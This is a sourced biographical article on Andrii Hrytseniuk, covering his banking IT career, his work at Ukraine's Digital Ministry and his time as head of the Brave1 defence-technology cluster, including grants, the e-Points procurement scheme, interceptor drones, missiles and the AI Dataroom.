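# Andrii Hrytseniuk: his career and his time as head of Ukraine's Brave1 defence-technology cluster

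## His career in banking and at the Digital Ministry, to spring 2025

Andrii Hrytseniuk is a Ukrainian technology manager who ran IT at large banks, joined Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation in 2023 and became head of Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, in spring 2025. He has since left that post. Brave1 announced his departure on 19 October 2026, and Militarnyi's *Andrii Hrytseniuk Steps Down as Head of Brave1 Defense Cluster* (2026) and LB.ua's *Андрій Гриценюк йде з посади СЕО Brave1* (2026) reported it the same day.

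### Brave1 and the Innovation Development Fund

Brave1 helps Ukrainian developers turn ideas for military equipment into products that troops can use. It offers them grants, testing, technical advice and introductions to military units. According to IT Arena's *Andrii Hrytseniuk*, a speaker biography from a technology conference, the cluster finds technologies that could give an advantage on the battlefield, manages their development and brings them into wider use at the front.

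The Ministry of Digital Transformation (the Digital Ministry) and Mykhailo Fedorov, who then led it, started the Brave1 cluster in 2023, during the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion. In a January 2026 interview with the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua, *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, Hrytseniuk explained that Brave1 grew out of the "Army of Drones", an earlier programme that Fedorov had also proposed.

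Laser designators were one of the gaps that Brave1 tried to fill. An aircraft or drone points a designator at a target so that a guided shell can home in on the laser spot. At the start of the war Ukraine had no designators of its own and used only its partners'. Brave1 financed Ukrainian designs from the beginning and gave companies further grants for them in 2024. By January 2026, Hrytseniuk said, Ukrainian designators were working.

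Companies, sole traders and private individuals could all apply for the grants. In November 2024 a grant could reach 8 million hryvnias per development, a little under $200,000, according to a presentation on grants by OLX (2024), the classified-advertising company. Recipients could use the money to build a prototype, test it or improve its technical performance, and could spend it on wages, equipment, materials, parts and other work the project needed.

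Eight institutions founded Brave1. Hrytseniuk named four of them in the interview: the Ministry of Defence, the General Staff, the National Security and Defence Council and the Ministry of Economy. A supervisory board of state representatives and independent members oversees the cluster. Brave1 is therefore formally more than one ministry's project, although the Digital Ministry announced the changes in its leadership.

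Natalia Kushnerska ran Brave1 from April 2023. The cluster grew quickly in the last year before Hrytseniuk's team took over, according to dev.ua's *Top managers are being replaced at the Innovation Development Fund*, a report on a ministry announcement of June 2025. The number of developments on its platform rose from 1,600 to more than 3,600. The number codified to NATO standards with Brave1's support, a step towards regular military supply, rose from 60 to 300. Grants for defence innovation rose from $3 million to $50 million. These figures don't show how many of the products reached the front or how well they worked there.

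In early 2025 Brave1 merged with the Ukrainian Startup Fund, which supported civilian start-ups, to form the Innovation Development Fund. Kushnerska became the new Fund's director, the news agency UNN reported in *The Ministry of Digital Transformation announced the new director*. The civilian side was the smaller of the two by funding. Since 2023 the Startup Fund had issued 45 grants worth over $1.5 million with the help of international donors, and more than 250 grants worth over €10 million through the Seeds of Bravery programme. The director of the merged Fund and the chief executive of Brave1 are separate jobs, and Hrytseniuk held only the one at Brave1.

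### PrivatBank and Alfa-Bank Ukraine

The Digital Ministry issued a short biography of Hrytseniuk when it announced his appointment. According to dev.ua's report of the biography, he had over 20 years of experience in IT, digital transformation and crisis management, had worked as IT director in Ukraine's largest banks, and was named Chief Information Officer of the Year in 2022 by the British magazine *The Banker*.

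The ministry did not name the banks. One of them was Alfa-Bank Ukraine, which itself identified Hrytseniuk as its IT director and as the winner of the same award. Another was very probably PrivatBank, where a man of the same name held the same kind of job a few years earlier. No document ties the PrivatBank manager to the later head of Brave1 directly, but the name, the profession and the ministry's reference to the country's largest banks all fit. (English-language pages spell the surname both Hrytseniuk and Hrytsenyuk.)

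PrivatBank (2019) announced that its supervisory board had accepted the resignation of Alexander Dreling, the management board member responsible for IT, on 18 February 2019, and that Hrytseniuk would succeed him. Dreling had arrived in 2016, when the state nationalised the bank and it urgently needed to stabilise its computer systems and keep operating. Hrytseniuk took over after that emergency. On 1 October 2019 the wholly state-owned bank was Ukraine's largest by assets, with 2,208 branches and 22,400 employees, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Finance's *JSC PB "PRIVATBANK"*.

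He seems to have stayed for about a year and a half. Zonebourse's *Andriy Hrytseniuk*, a profile on a French financial-data site, gives 1 September 2020 as the end of his technology post. Such sites compile their entries from other records and make mistakes, but the date fits PrivatBank's *Зміни в керівництві ПриватБанку* (2025), in which the supervisory board thanked Mariusz Kaczmarek, who was leaving in March 2025, for five years as both chief operating officer and chief information officer. That puts Kaczmarek in charge of IT from some point in 2020.

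By 2022 Hrytseniuk was IT director of Alfa-Bank Ukraine. The bank had belonged to a private holding company in Luxembourg since 2004 and renamed itself Sense Bank in 2022, according to its *About the bank*. Its main product for ordinary customers was a mobile app, Sense SuperApp. The bank reported in *Alfa-Bank Ukraine Won the International Award from The Banker* (2022) that the app had gained 1.5 million users in its first year and had received 17 updates, which added 52 functions.

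After the invasion, the app became the only way some customers could reach the bank. Customers who had fled abroad could register a foreign phone number, and support staff were available by video chat around the clock. The bank released about 30 more products in the early months of the war and kept adding new features every two weeks.

*The Banker* gave the bank its 2022 award for digital innovation in Central and Eastern Europe for this modernisation. Hrytseniuk won his personal award in the same annual competition, whose jury considers a bank's digital strategy, the changes it has made and how they benefit customers. The bank did not report why the jury chose him or what he contributed to the app. An IT director is normally responsible for the systems such an app runs on, so the two awards probably reflect much the same work.

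There is no reliable public information on where he studied, which employers he had before 2019 or when he started at Alfa-Bank. By mid-2025 he had worked in IT for more than 20 years, so he entered the field in 2005 or earlier, some 14 years before the PrivatBank appointment. In the January 2026 interview he told dev.ua that since 2022 he had often regretted having neither combat experience nor a suitable military education.

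### Public services at the Digital Ministry

Hrytseniuk joined the Digital Ministry in 2023. His exact post there is not public. Almost all the information about his work there comes from the ministry's own biography of him, as dev.ua reported it, which uses different words for different projects.

It credited him with managing the development of Diia and Mriia. Diia ("action") is the state app and portal that Ukrainians use to carry official documents on their phones and apply for public services. Mriia ("dream") is an education app for schools.

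For three other projects the ministry wrote that he had played "a key role", which could mean anything from leading the work to solving one hard part of it:

- eOselia is a state housing-loan service, which helps people buy a home on easier terms than an ordinary mortgage.
- Military bonds are government bonds that people buy to help finance the war. The buyer lends the state money and gets it back later with interest.
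- Online marriage lets a couple marry remotely, without going to a registry office.

He was already familiar with the bonds. Alfa-Bank Ukraine began selling them to its customers in spring 2022, the year he won his award as the bank's IT director, and quickly collected 1 billion hryvnias, according to Sense Bank's *Sense SuperApp is the Best Ukrainian Digital Bank of 2021*. The bank says it was the first in the market to offer them in a mobile app.

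All of these credits need some caution, because the ministry was presenting its own employee as the new head of an organisation it had helped to create, and had every reason to put his work in a good light. It did not describe the teams around him or separate his decisions from theirs. Seven months later dev.ua introduced him more modestly, as someone who had taken part in developing and launching a number of key digital products. It is credible that he worked on these services, but harder to judge how much of each one was his.

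### The system for earmarked payments

The ministry's most specific claim is that Hrytseniuk designed an anti-fraud system for state payments. The English version of dev.ua calls it "dyed funds", which looks like a machine translation. The idea is that money is marked for a particular purpose, as if someone had coloured the banknotes, and the recipient can spend it only on that purpose.

A hypothetical example shows why a state might want this. Suppose it gives a family 100,000 hryvnias to repair a damaged house and pays the money into the account that also receives the family's wages. If the family buys a television the next day, nobody can tell whether the grant or the wages paid for it. Officials can later ask for receipts and demand repayment if they fall short, but by then the family has spent the money.

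Earmarking moves the check to before the purchase. Typically, the state pays the 100,000 hryvnias into a separate account with its own card. When the family uses the card, the shop's payment terminal sends the bank the amount and a code for the shop's line of business. The bank compares the code with the programme's list, approving a payment to a builders' merchant and declining one to an electronics shop. It must also block cash withdrawals and transfers to the family's other accounts, since the family could then spend the money on anything.

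Money can still be misspent under a system like this. The code describes only the shop, so a television bought at a hardware store would pass the check. A dishonest seller could also record a sale of cement and hand over something else. The state can tighten the rules by admitting only approved sellers or asking for an invoice before each payment, but every extra check slows legitimate repairs.

The ministry has not explained which of these controls Hrytseniuk's system uses. It said that state aid payments were built on the system, including e-Support, which pays aid to individuals, and e-Recovery, which helps people whose homes the war has damaged. It did not say when the system was designed or give figures on misuse with and without it, so the system's effect on fraud remains unknown.

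Brave1 made a similar change to its own grants in 2025, and this time Hrytseniuk described the steps. A company that applies for a grant submits an estimate of its costs. Previously, it paid its suppliers straight away, reported afterwards, and had to return any grant money spent outside the estimate. The sums were usually small, and he put most of the violations down to technical errors. Brave1 then brought in partner banks, which hold the companies' grant accounts and check expenses before the money leaves. Both changes replace a demand for repayment with a check in advance, but he did not connect this procedure with "dyed funds", and the two may be technically unrelated.

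### Military work before Brave1

Hrytseniuk told dev.ua that he had been involved in many military projects at the ministry, so Brave1 "wasn't exactly a clean slate" for him. He gave the example of Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of equipment for military units, whose functions and user interface he had helped to work out before he moved to the cluster.

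## Appointment to Brave1 in 2025 and how he ran it

### The change of leadership

In early June 2025 the Digital Ministry announced that Hrytseniuk would lead Brave1 with a new team of civilian and military specialists. Natalia Kushnerska, who had run the cluster from 2023 and then the merged Innovation Development Fund, was leaving. The ministry said she would take another role among the organisations around it, but dev.ua reported that by the start of August she had joined Roboneers, a private maker of ground robots.

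Militarnyi dated Hrytseniuk's start to May 2025, while dev.ua wrote in January 2026 that he had taken over at the beginning of the previous summer. Kushnerska was still head on 25 April, the date of Ukrinform's interview *Natalia Kushnerska, CEO at the Brave1 defense tech cluster* (2025). At the end of May, dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs will lay off 200 employees* described a reorganisation still in preparation, which would also bring 300 military personnel into Brave1. He probably began work in May, shortly before the ministry announced the change.

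The ministry gave Hrytseniuk the job of finding military technologies and managing their development. He also had to coordinate with the government, the General Staff and military units so that the industry could respond quickly to new technical problems in the war. Viktor Rudenko became acting director of the Fund and later its director. He had spent over 15 years in public administration and since 2022 had worked on regulations that made it simpler for the state to buy new kinds of weapons.

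The Fund held the money and signed the contracts. The government created it in 2018, and its grant rules of May 2024 already named it as the provider of Brave1 grants, before the merger of early 2025. Brave1 had no such legal basis; the Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state auditor, noted in *Розвиток інновацій та технологій для потреб оборони під час воєнного стану* (2025) that no law or regulation defined the term "Brave1" or its limits. When Hrytseniuk told journalists in June 2026 "We are a separate legal entity" (quoted in dev.ua's *Sooner or later it will happen*), he was probably speaking of the Fund. He could shape what Brave1 looked for and how it worked with companies, but the supervisory board made the final decision on grants.

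### What he inherited

When the ministry announced Hrytseniuk's appointment, it reported that Brave1 had grown rapidly, to more than 3,600 registered developments and $50 million in grants. That growth came in Kushnerska's last year, before he arrived. She had already reported more than 3,500 registered solutions from over 1,500 companies in *ShaBlia turrets, Rys platforms, Liut combat robot*, an interview she gave Ukrinform as head of the cluster.

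Budget documents allow a firmer comparison of the years. Developers submitted 649 applications to the grant programme in 2024, according to the Digital Ministry's *Звіт про виконання паспорта бюджетної програми на 2024 рік*. The supervisory board approved 337, and the Fund signed 289 contracts, three of them through a competition. The ministry had planned 564. It attributed the shortfall partly to a cyberattack on 19 December, which shut down state registers and held up 49 contracts, and partly to a decision to move money into competitions with much larger grants. In 2023 the same budget line, which opened only in the second half of the year, paid for 52 grants, according to the ministry's *Результати оцінки ефективності бюджетної програми за 2024 рік*.

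The ministry's budget report for 2025 covers roughly five months under Kushnerska and seven under Hrytseniuk. The table compares the 2025 results with the 2024 results, the ministry's 2025 plan as revised that October, and its plan for 2026.

| Year | State money for the Fund (billion hryvnias) | Contracts planned | Contracts signed | Competitions planned | Competitions held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
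| 2024 | 1.50 | 564 | 289 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 5.76 | 416 | 311 | 11 | 5 |
| 2026 | 4.99 (planned) | 232 | | 7 | |

The state's payment to the Fund almost quadrupled in 2025, while the number of contracts rose by less than 8 per cent. Larger awards explain at least part of the difference. Competitions, in which the state asks for a particular kind of weapon, pay far more than ordinary grants. For the period from January 2024 to June 2025, the Accounting Chamber counted 10 competition contracts worth 2.25 billion hryvnias, an average of about 225 million each, and 437 ordinary grants worth 745 million, an average of about 1.7 million each.

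Only three of those ten competition contracts date from 2024, so the Fund must have signed the other seven in the first half of 2025. This means the Fund had started shifting to large awards before Hrytseniuk arrived or in his first weeks, and he continued the shift. Under him, the Fund also missed its targets for 2025, which the ministry had revised when he had been in the job for over four months. By the end of the year, it had signed three quarters of the planned contracts and held fewer than half of the planned competitions. The ministry gave no reason for the shortfall in its report on the year.

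### Choosing and supervising projects

Hrytseniuk came to this work without military training, but he told dev.ua that nobody could manage it without some expertise in the subject. He asked scientists and soldiers to teach him in sessions of a few hours, each on a specific problem. He spent about a week on lasers, thermal imaging and air defence. That is enough time to learn to follow engineers' discussions but hardly enough to resolve their disagreements, and he relied heavily on outside specialists to run projects.

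He described a cycle for deciding what to fund. Brave1 looked for a field where Ukraine needed a breakthrough but had few or no products, made it a priority and pressed companies to work on it. Once enough projects were under way and finished products existed, Brave1 removed the field from its priorities and left further development to the market, but still helped companies with particular problems.

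By January 2026 Brave1 was already revising the priorities it had set the previous summer. FPV drones (small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera), ground robots that carry supplies, and explosive-laden naval drones were no longer at the top of the list.

This policy is difficult to time. Brave1 could withdraw support before young companies have customers, or stay too long and pay for things that manufacturers would have made anyway. Hrytseniuk gave no threshold for "enough" products, so the decision seems to have been a matter of judgement.

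Brave1 supervised missile projects more closely, reviewing progress with each company every week or two instead of waiting for the result due under the contract. When a project fell behind, Brave1 brought in soldiers or academics who knew the problem. It had signed cooperation memoranda with eight Ukrainian universities and the Dutch research organisation TNO for this purpose.

One developer of heat-seeking guidance heads, for example, was buying sensors from several countries to experiment with, but was not an expert on them. Brave1 introduced a Ukrainian specialist, and within a few days the two had reviewed the planned purchases and removed those that certainly wouldn't suit. A maker of anti-aircraft missiles needed advice on whether to let its missile roll in flight and adjust the guidance system to match, or stop the roll and use simpler guidance. Hrytseniuk chose both examples himself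 and named neither company, so they illustrate the method but are weaker evidence of its success.

Government rules barred military units with their own workshops from receiving grants. Hrytseniuk didn't expect that to change. He wanted grants to lead to mass production, and thought brigades could never become large manufacturers.

He also credited Brave1 with initiating more than 30 legislative changes that were in force by January 2026, including some that made it easier to work with explosives. He didn't say how many of them dated from his time as head.

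### Grants, lawsuits and results

Hrytseniuk said that by January 2026 Brave1 had issued over 800 grants and had sued only 11 companies for repayment. He called lawsuits a last resort. A few companies had returned money voluntarily. The partner banks' advance checks were meant to prevent the need for such repayments.

He compared this record with venture capital, where one successful start-up in ten is commonly considered enough to recoup the investment in the other nine. He said Brave1's statistics were much better than the best in the world.

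The comparison doesn't hold because the two figures measure different things. Eleven suits in 800 grants, or about 1.4 per cent, is the share of grants that ended in court, while the nine start-ups in the venture-capital rule are businesses that didn't succeed. An investor doesn't normally sue a company merely for failing. A grant recipient can spend all the money as agreed, deliver a working prototype and then find that no unit wants it. Hrytseniuk acknowledged that some companies had failed to expand production, lost out to better products or found no investors, but those companies would not appear among the 11.

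He also said that more than 100 companies that had received grants were now successful, well-known businesses. With 800 grants awarded, that suggests a success rate of roughly one in eight, close to the investors' one in ten. The true share of companies may be higher, since one company can receive several grants. Many projects were also too young to judge, because the Fund had signed 311 of its contracts in 2025 alone.

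A state that wants weapons and buys no shares can reasonably accept more commercial failures than an investor. Hrytseniuk argued that even when a company closes, its people have gained experience and another manufacturer can hire them. Use by the army is therefore a better test than commercial survival, but the evidence on it is incomplete. The Accounting Chamber found that troops were already using some funded products in combat, including drones, ground robots, acoustic sensors and protected radios. It also found that the Fund lacked clear targets and a full system for grant recipients to report whether their products had reached practical use, which made the results hard to assess.

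Fedorov nevertheless cited the audit as evidence that the grants were effective, according to ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025). That was a generous reading, because the auditors had also criticised how the supervisory board chose projects. The board could disregard the evaluation scores and refuse funding without giving a reason. The Fund signed 329 contracts, worth 507 million hryvnias, from January 2024 to late February 2025, before its rules formally set out the programme's goals and priorities.

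The audit covered only Hrytseniuk's first weeks as head, so most of its criticism concerns the system he inherited. The Fund made its changes while he was head, and by May 2026 it had carried out seven of the eight recommendations addressed to it, according to the Accounting Chamber's follow-up report. It now had to monitor projects after the grant ended, recording whether production had started and whether the armed forces used the product. For one competition, the board had to give reasons if it rejected a higher-scoring project. Companies that broke new commitments on jobs and taxes faced a fine of 10 per cent of the grant. The Fund and its board adopted these rules, and his personal part in them is unknown.

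The ministry also replaced some of its measures of success. Its plan for 2026 set a target for 27 per cent of the technologies completed that year to succeed in tests or demonstrations. The ministry expected most projects to fall short of even that stage, which is still some way from regular use at the front.

### From a confirmed strike to a delivered drone

Hrytseniuk's best-known work at Brave1 was on the system that lets units exchange combat results for equipment. Both parts of the system existed before he became head. The reward scheme, officially called "Army of Drones. Bonus", began as a pilot in August 2024, according to NV's *Ukraine gamifies war with drone kill points* (2025). Brave1 Market opened in spring 2025 with more than 1,000 products, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*.

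Hrytseniuk had worked on the Market's design while still at the ministry, but he credited Fedorov with the idea and said it would certainly have appeared without his own involvement. At first the Market was a catalogue where soldiers could find and contact manufacturers. After Hrytseniuk moved to Brave1, his team added ordering and payment in e-Points. By the end of summer 2025, units could use their points to order drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare equipment directly on the site, according to dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard*.

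The process works as follows:

1. A drone crew hits a target and records the strike. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).
2. The unit uploads the evidence to Delta, the Ukrainian military's digital system for tracking the battlefield. In mid-2025 teams from the Digital Ministry and the state communications service checked it, NV reported.
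3. The unit receives points for the results that pass the check. Hrytseniuk gave some of the values to Christopher Petrov of the defence publisher Janes, in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*: 12 points for an enemy casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. A unit can also earn points by sending a robot on a supply run instead of soldiers.
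4. At the end of the month, the unit's total determines how much it can choose.
5. The unit logs in to Brave1 Market through Delta and orders what it wants. It can spend the points only there.
6. The manufacturer supplies the order. Before a company can sell through the Market, Brave1 checks it, and the state's Defence Procurement Agency checks it again when it signs a supply contract.

At these values, a unit that destroyed two tanks and inflicted ten casualties in a month would earn 200 points. Hrytseniuk gave Petrov no prices in points, so an outsider can't work out how many drones 200 points would buy.

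He said the main advantage was that soldiers, who know what they need, choose their own equipment instead of taking what an official in Kyiv has picked. He also claimed a drastic cut in delivery times, but gave dev.ua no data to support it. He said manufacturers had gained too. The state had rarely bought some good products, so their makers relied on volunteers and charities and sometimes ran at 10 to 20 per cent of capacity. He said orders through the Market and DOT-Chain Defence, a separate state purchasing system, had sharply raised their output.

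The scheme became large. Fedorov said that units had received more than 181,000 items through it in the first months of 2026, and 95 per cent of drone units had joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Petrov reported Brave1 data showing that units earned 914,101 points in May 2026. The leading unit, a special operations centre of Ukraine's security service, earned 11 per cent of them.

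Officials also use the points to direct fire. In autumn 2025 they doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. Hrytseniuk told The Washington Post that Russian forces had pulled their vehicles back from the front, where drones quickly destroyed them, and were relying on small groups of infantry instead. Ukrainian officials counted more than 35,200 Russian soldiers killed or disabled by drones in April 2026, the highest figure in at least several months. Russia's practice of sending masses of infantry against Ukrainian positions contributed to that figure, and the higher reward may have too, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

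### Competition between units

A system that ranks units and equips the winners may discourage them from helping each other. Several people complained about this under a post by Fedorov in summer 2025, dev.ua reported. One, who described himself as a soldier, compared the units to boys playing football in a yard, each running for goal and never passing. He wrote that reconnaissance crews earned no points at the time, yet when they found a target everyone flew at it, and that friendly drones had collided and exploded. Another user wrote that units were sharing information less often and that he frequently heard this from servicemen.

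In his January 2026 interview with dev.ua, Hrytseniuk responded to the charge that units were hiding information. "We have not seen this at all", he said, though he allowed that there might be isolated cases. He said brigades readily shared technical developments. The Khartiia brigade, for instance, had built its own model for managing ground robots and was explaining it to others.

This answers only part of the complaint. A brigade can teach another how to organise its robots without losing points, but may lose some if it tells a neighbour where a tank is hiding. He was more convincing when he argued that Brave1 and the military kept correcting the system. They had added points for laying mines, robot supply missions and artillery, and had taken up reconnaissance pilots' demand for a share. If the crew that finds a target also earns points, it has less reason to keep the location to itself.

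The journalist Yurii Butusov had seen some of these problems before Hrytseniuk took over. In *Destruction rating* (2025), Butusov investigated a brigade that reported the most destroyed targets in its area in December 2024. The brigade had fought very well, but its records counted some dead soldiers more than once and listed an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. Officials deducted 300 points and arranged for neighbouring units to check each other's claims. Butusov supported the ranking and had once proposed such a system, but he warned that showing units each other's results led them to compete for targets. He suggested separate rankings for units that defend their own sector and those that operate across many.

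Andriy Poltoratskyi, a drone commander, gave a more reassuring account in the Guardian article *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025). He said that crews, groups and even senior commanders competed, but that when the Russians launched an offensive, everyone stopped competing and worked together, regardless of the points on offer.

Both a supporter of the system and its critics report competition for targets, so it is well attested. The narrower claim that units withhold information rests on individual testimony, as does Hrytseniuk's denial. Brave1 could test the claim with its own data, for example by comparing how quickly units reported targets to their neighbours before and after joining the scheme, but it has published no such comparison.

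Critics have also questioned what the points reward. Ryan O'Leary, a former company commander, argued in early 2026 that e-Points for infantry targets gave units a false incentive, and that Ukraine was fixated on enemy soldiers near the front while losing the fight deeper behind it. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, replied that the problem was resources, as Gleb Gusev recounted in the Ukrainian magazine Babel. The military analyst Michael Kofman told The Washington Post that killing infantry alone would not win the war, and that Ukraine most needed to expand its strikes at greater depth. Officials can address part of this criticism by changing the point values, and in 2026 they continued to add kinds of mission, including sniper operations and army aviation, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* (2026).

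## The technologies he put first, including AI and autonomy

About three months into the job, Hrytseniuk told the US defence site The War Zone that Brave1 would open a "very big grant program" for AI and missiles the following week. Army Recognition's *Ukraine develops indigenous air defense systems to reduce reliance* dates the interview, published in The War Zone's *Ukraine Is Working To Develop Its Own Air Defense Systems*, to 27 August 2025. Ukraine needed both for air defence because Russia was launching large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly into their targets and explode, and Ukraine had used up much of its stock of anti-aircraft missiles.

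### Private missile makers

Hrytseniuk said in that interview that no private company in Ukraine built missiles when Brave1 started, and that dozens now did. Brave1 had begun its missile programme at the end of 2024, under Kushnerska, and he described the new grants as the programme's next wave. Some companies were testing missiles on Brave1's ranges, and troops had already used a few in combat. In September 2025 he told Radio NV that more than 40 Ukrainian companies were developing rocket weapons. *How AI and Drone Swarms Are Changing the Ukrainian Battlefield* (Low, 2025) republished that interview.

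He cared most about price. He told The War Zone that making the new missiles work with Western systems such as Patriot would be difficult and raise their cost, so Brave1 was willing to support some weapons that did not yet meet NATO standards.

By January 2026 Brave1 had held competitions for anti-aircraft missiles, short-range ballistic missiles and AI, and was running another for explosives. In December it had announced another programme for Ukrainian-made components. Hrytseniuk told dev.ua that eight companies had just won contracts in the latest missile competition, for missiles ranging from very small to several metres long.

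He later gave Forbes Ukraine more detail about the air-defence part, which LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026) summarised. In the second half of 2025, six companies received more than 1 billion hryvnias, an average of at least 167 million each, for small anti-aircraft missiles and their launchers, radars and guidance heads. The six probably overlap with the eight, but he did not say by how much.

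The competition capped the cost of a launch at $20,000 to $25,000. Hrytseniuk put the price of a jet-powered Shahed at $100,000 to $150,000. Even at $25,000 a launch and $100,000 a drone, Ukraine could fire four missiles at one drone without spending more than Russia had. Companies also struggled to get parts that had only one manufacturer in Ukraine or none. Brave1 gave eight grants of up to 8 million hryvnias each for rocket fuel alone.

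Results came more slowly than the funding. In September 2025 Hrytseniuk expected the new missiles to achieve verified shoot-downs of Shaheds before the end of that year. Almost a year later, he gave Forbes Ukraine a count for a different target. He said that by mid-August 2026 the military had shot down four Banderols, small Russian missile-drones, with a system that a Brave1 grant had helped to create. The figure is his own, and LB.ua did not identify the system. Companies signed the latest missile contracts in January 2026 and had 12 to 18 months to fulfil them, so those products were not due until 2027.

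### Interceptor drones and the Octopus licence

Hrytseniuk often cited interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, as an example of how Brave1 could create a market. A few brigades began experimenting with them in late 2023 and early 2024, more than a year before he took over. The interceptors first targeted Russian reconnaissance drones and later Shaheds. Brave1 brought manufacturers into the field, gave them grants and feedback, and helped test the drones and train crews. Hrytseniuk expected many companies to enter at first and the weaker ones to drop out later.

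In August 2025 Hrytseniuk said that 62 companies had interceptor drones in testing or in use. In May 2026 he said that more than 150 companies were producing them and that Ukraine could make over 2,000 a day, according to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*. In summer 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky had talked of deploying 1,000 a day. The 2,000 figure refers to production capacity, and Hrytseniuk did not say how many the army was receiving.

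He also said that interceptors now accounted for most of the Shaheds destroyed, but declined to give the number for a recent attack. Petrov writes in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that Fedorov, as defence minister, also reported better interception rates. Both men had helped to run the programme they were describing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

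Some interceptor drones cost about $1,000, while a Patriot missile costs more than $5 million. But Hrytseniuk said in May 2026 that "interceptors will never replace Patriot", because Ukraine still needed Patriot against ballistic and hypersonic missiles.

Octopus, one of the interceptors he praised most, came from outside the grant system. Ukrainian military specialists designed it with British engineers, and the state then licensed private companies, free of charge, to produce it. Since military workshops could not receive Brave1 grants, the licence offered another way to get a design from soldiers into factories. By January 2026, 15 companies had signed contracts. Hrytseniuk told dev.ua that all of them were setting up production and some had already started, while many were still testing their first samples. He did not say how many Octopus drones the companies had delivered.

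### Making mass drone attacks unprofitable

In the same interview, Hrytseniuk said his first task for 2026 was to "close the sky as tightly as possible" with Ukrainian technology, so that Russia would lose by sending more Shaheds and see no point in doing so. He promised only "good progress" towards this by the end of the year. He also expected combat lasers to be used that year against small drones at short range, but did not think they would be ready for Shaheds.

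Ukraine already had a price advantage whenever a cheap interceptor hit a Shahed. But Russia also gains from every drone that gets through, so it can have a reason to keep attacking even when the defence is cheap and very effective. In May 2026 Hrytseniuk told The War Zone that Russia had launched more than 1,300 Shaheds in the previous 24 hours, and cited an air force figure that Ukraine had hit 97 per cent of all Shaheds. If that rate held for the attack, about 40 drones got past the defences in one day.

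Russia also turned to jet-powered drones, which fly several times faster than propeller-driven ones and are harder to intercept. Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the president's office, said that Russia had greatly increased its use of them and would add more because it saw that they worked. LB.ua reported that from the night of 27 August, Russia sent small groups of drones, many of them jet-powered, at the Kyiv region almost continuously. Janes reported that Russia planned to make half of its long-range attack drones jet-powered.

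Brave1 responded by funding several types of faster interceptor, some with much cheaper engines than others. On 29 August Yevhen Khmara, by then defence minister, said Ukraine had four potential interceptors that could bring down jet-powered Shaheds. On 1 October Hrytseniuk said serial production had begun for some models that had performed very well, according to Завтра.UA's *Керівник Brave1: почалось серійне виробництво дронів-перехоплювачів* (2026), which cited the news outlet Novyny.LIVE. He probably meant the newer, faster models, because he was talking about defences against Russia's new drones and Ukraine had been producing ordinary interceptors in large numbers for months. He added that interceptors were "not a panacea" and that no single weapon would solve the problem.

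That message was more cautious than his January one. Ukraine had more interceptors, and at least some cost far less than their targets, but Russia had not drawn the conclusion he wanted. By early autumn it was expanding its attacks and investing in better drones.

### The AI competition and the Dataroom

Ukraine had many AI projects when Hrytseniuk arrived, but few had changed the fighting on a large scale. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that, as of early June 2025, neither side had used AI drones at scale, although both were adding limited AI functions to new models. According to Resilience Media, Brave1 had more than 300 AI developments on its register that autumn, and the military was using over 70 of them.

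The AI part of the grant programme he announced in August 2025 became a competition in five categories. In a January 2026 interview he described these categories as the most relevant at the time, but he did not list them or name the winners, so it is hard to trace the money to particular products.

The Brave1 Dataroom, which opened on 20 January 2026, is a secure computing environment where Ukrainian companies can train and test AI models on data from the war. Brave1 built it with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that had worked with Ukraine since 2022 (Lunden, 2026, *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"*). The Ministry of Defence, the Digital Ministry, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute also took part (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*).

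Software needs many recorded examples to learn to recognise a Shahed drone. A model trained only on footage from clear days may fail at night or in cloud, and a young company can hardly collect enough combat footage by itself. The Brave1 Dataroom supplies recordings of different aerial targets from several kinds of sensor, in varied weather and at different times of day. Its first purpose was to help developers build autonomous systems that detect and intercept drones, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*.

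Only Ukrainian industry had access to the Dataroom at its launch, mainly because the data were sensitive, according to Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). A June interview in LB.ua (2026) described the Dataroom and Avengers, a Ministry of Defence initiative, as the two main channels through which manufacturers received datasets.

More than 100 companies later used the Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry said real combat data made target recognition significantly more accurate and autonomous interceptors more effective. The number of users shows that companies wanted the data, but the claim about accuracy comes from one of the project's partners. Hrytseniuk headed the cluster that ran the Dataroom, but how far he shaped it himself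 is unknown.

### From one operator per drone to many drones

Hrytseniuk's second task for 2026 was autonomy. He wanted Ukraine to destroy many more targets without needing one person for every drone, and so without putting more soldiers on the battlefield.

He had explained the steps towards this to Radio NV in September 2025. At first, one pilot flew one drone by hand. Then AI began to help at the end of the flight, when hills or jamming often cut the radio link, so the drone could complete an attack the pilot had begun. Next, one pilot could direct several drones in a group. The last step was a swarm, in which many drones operate together even without a link to a person.

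He said the first swarm technologies were already in use but not on a mass scale. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported the same month that Ukrainian forces had carried out over a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer, which lets a group of drones decide which strikes first. However, it also reported that the technology had proved much harder to build than expected.

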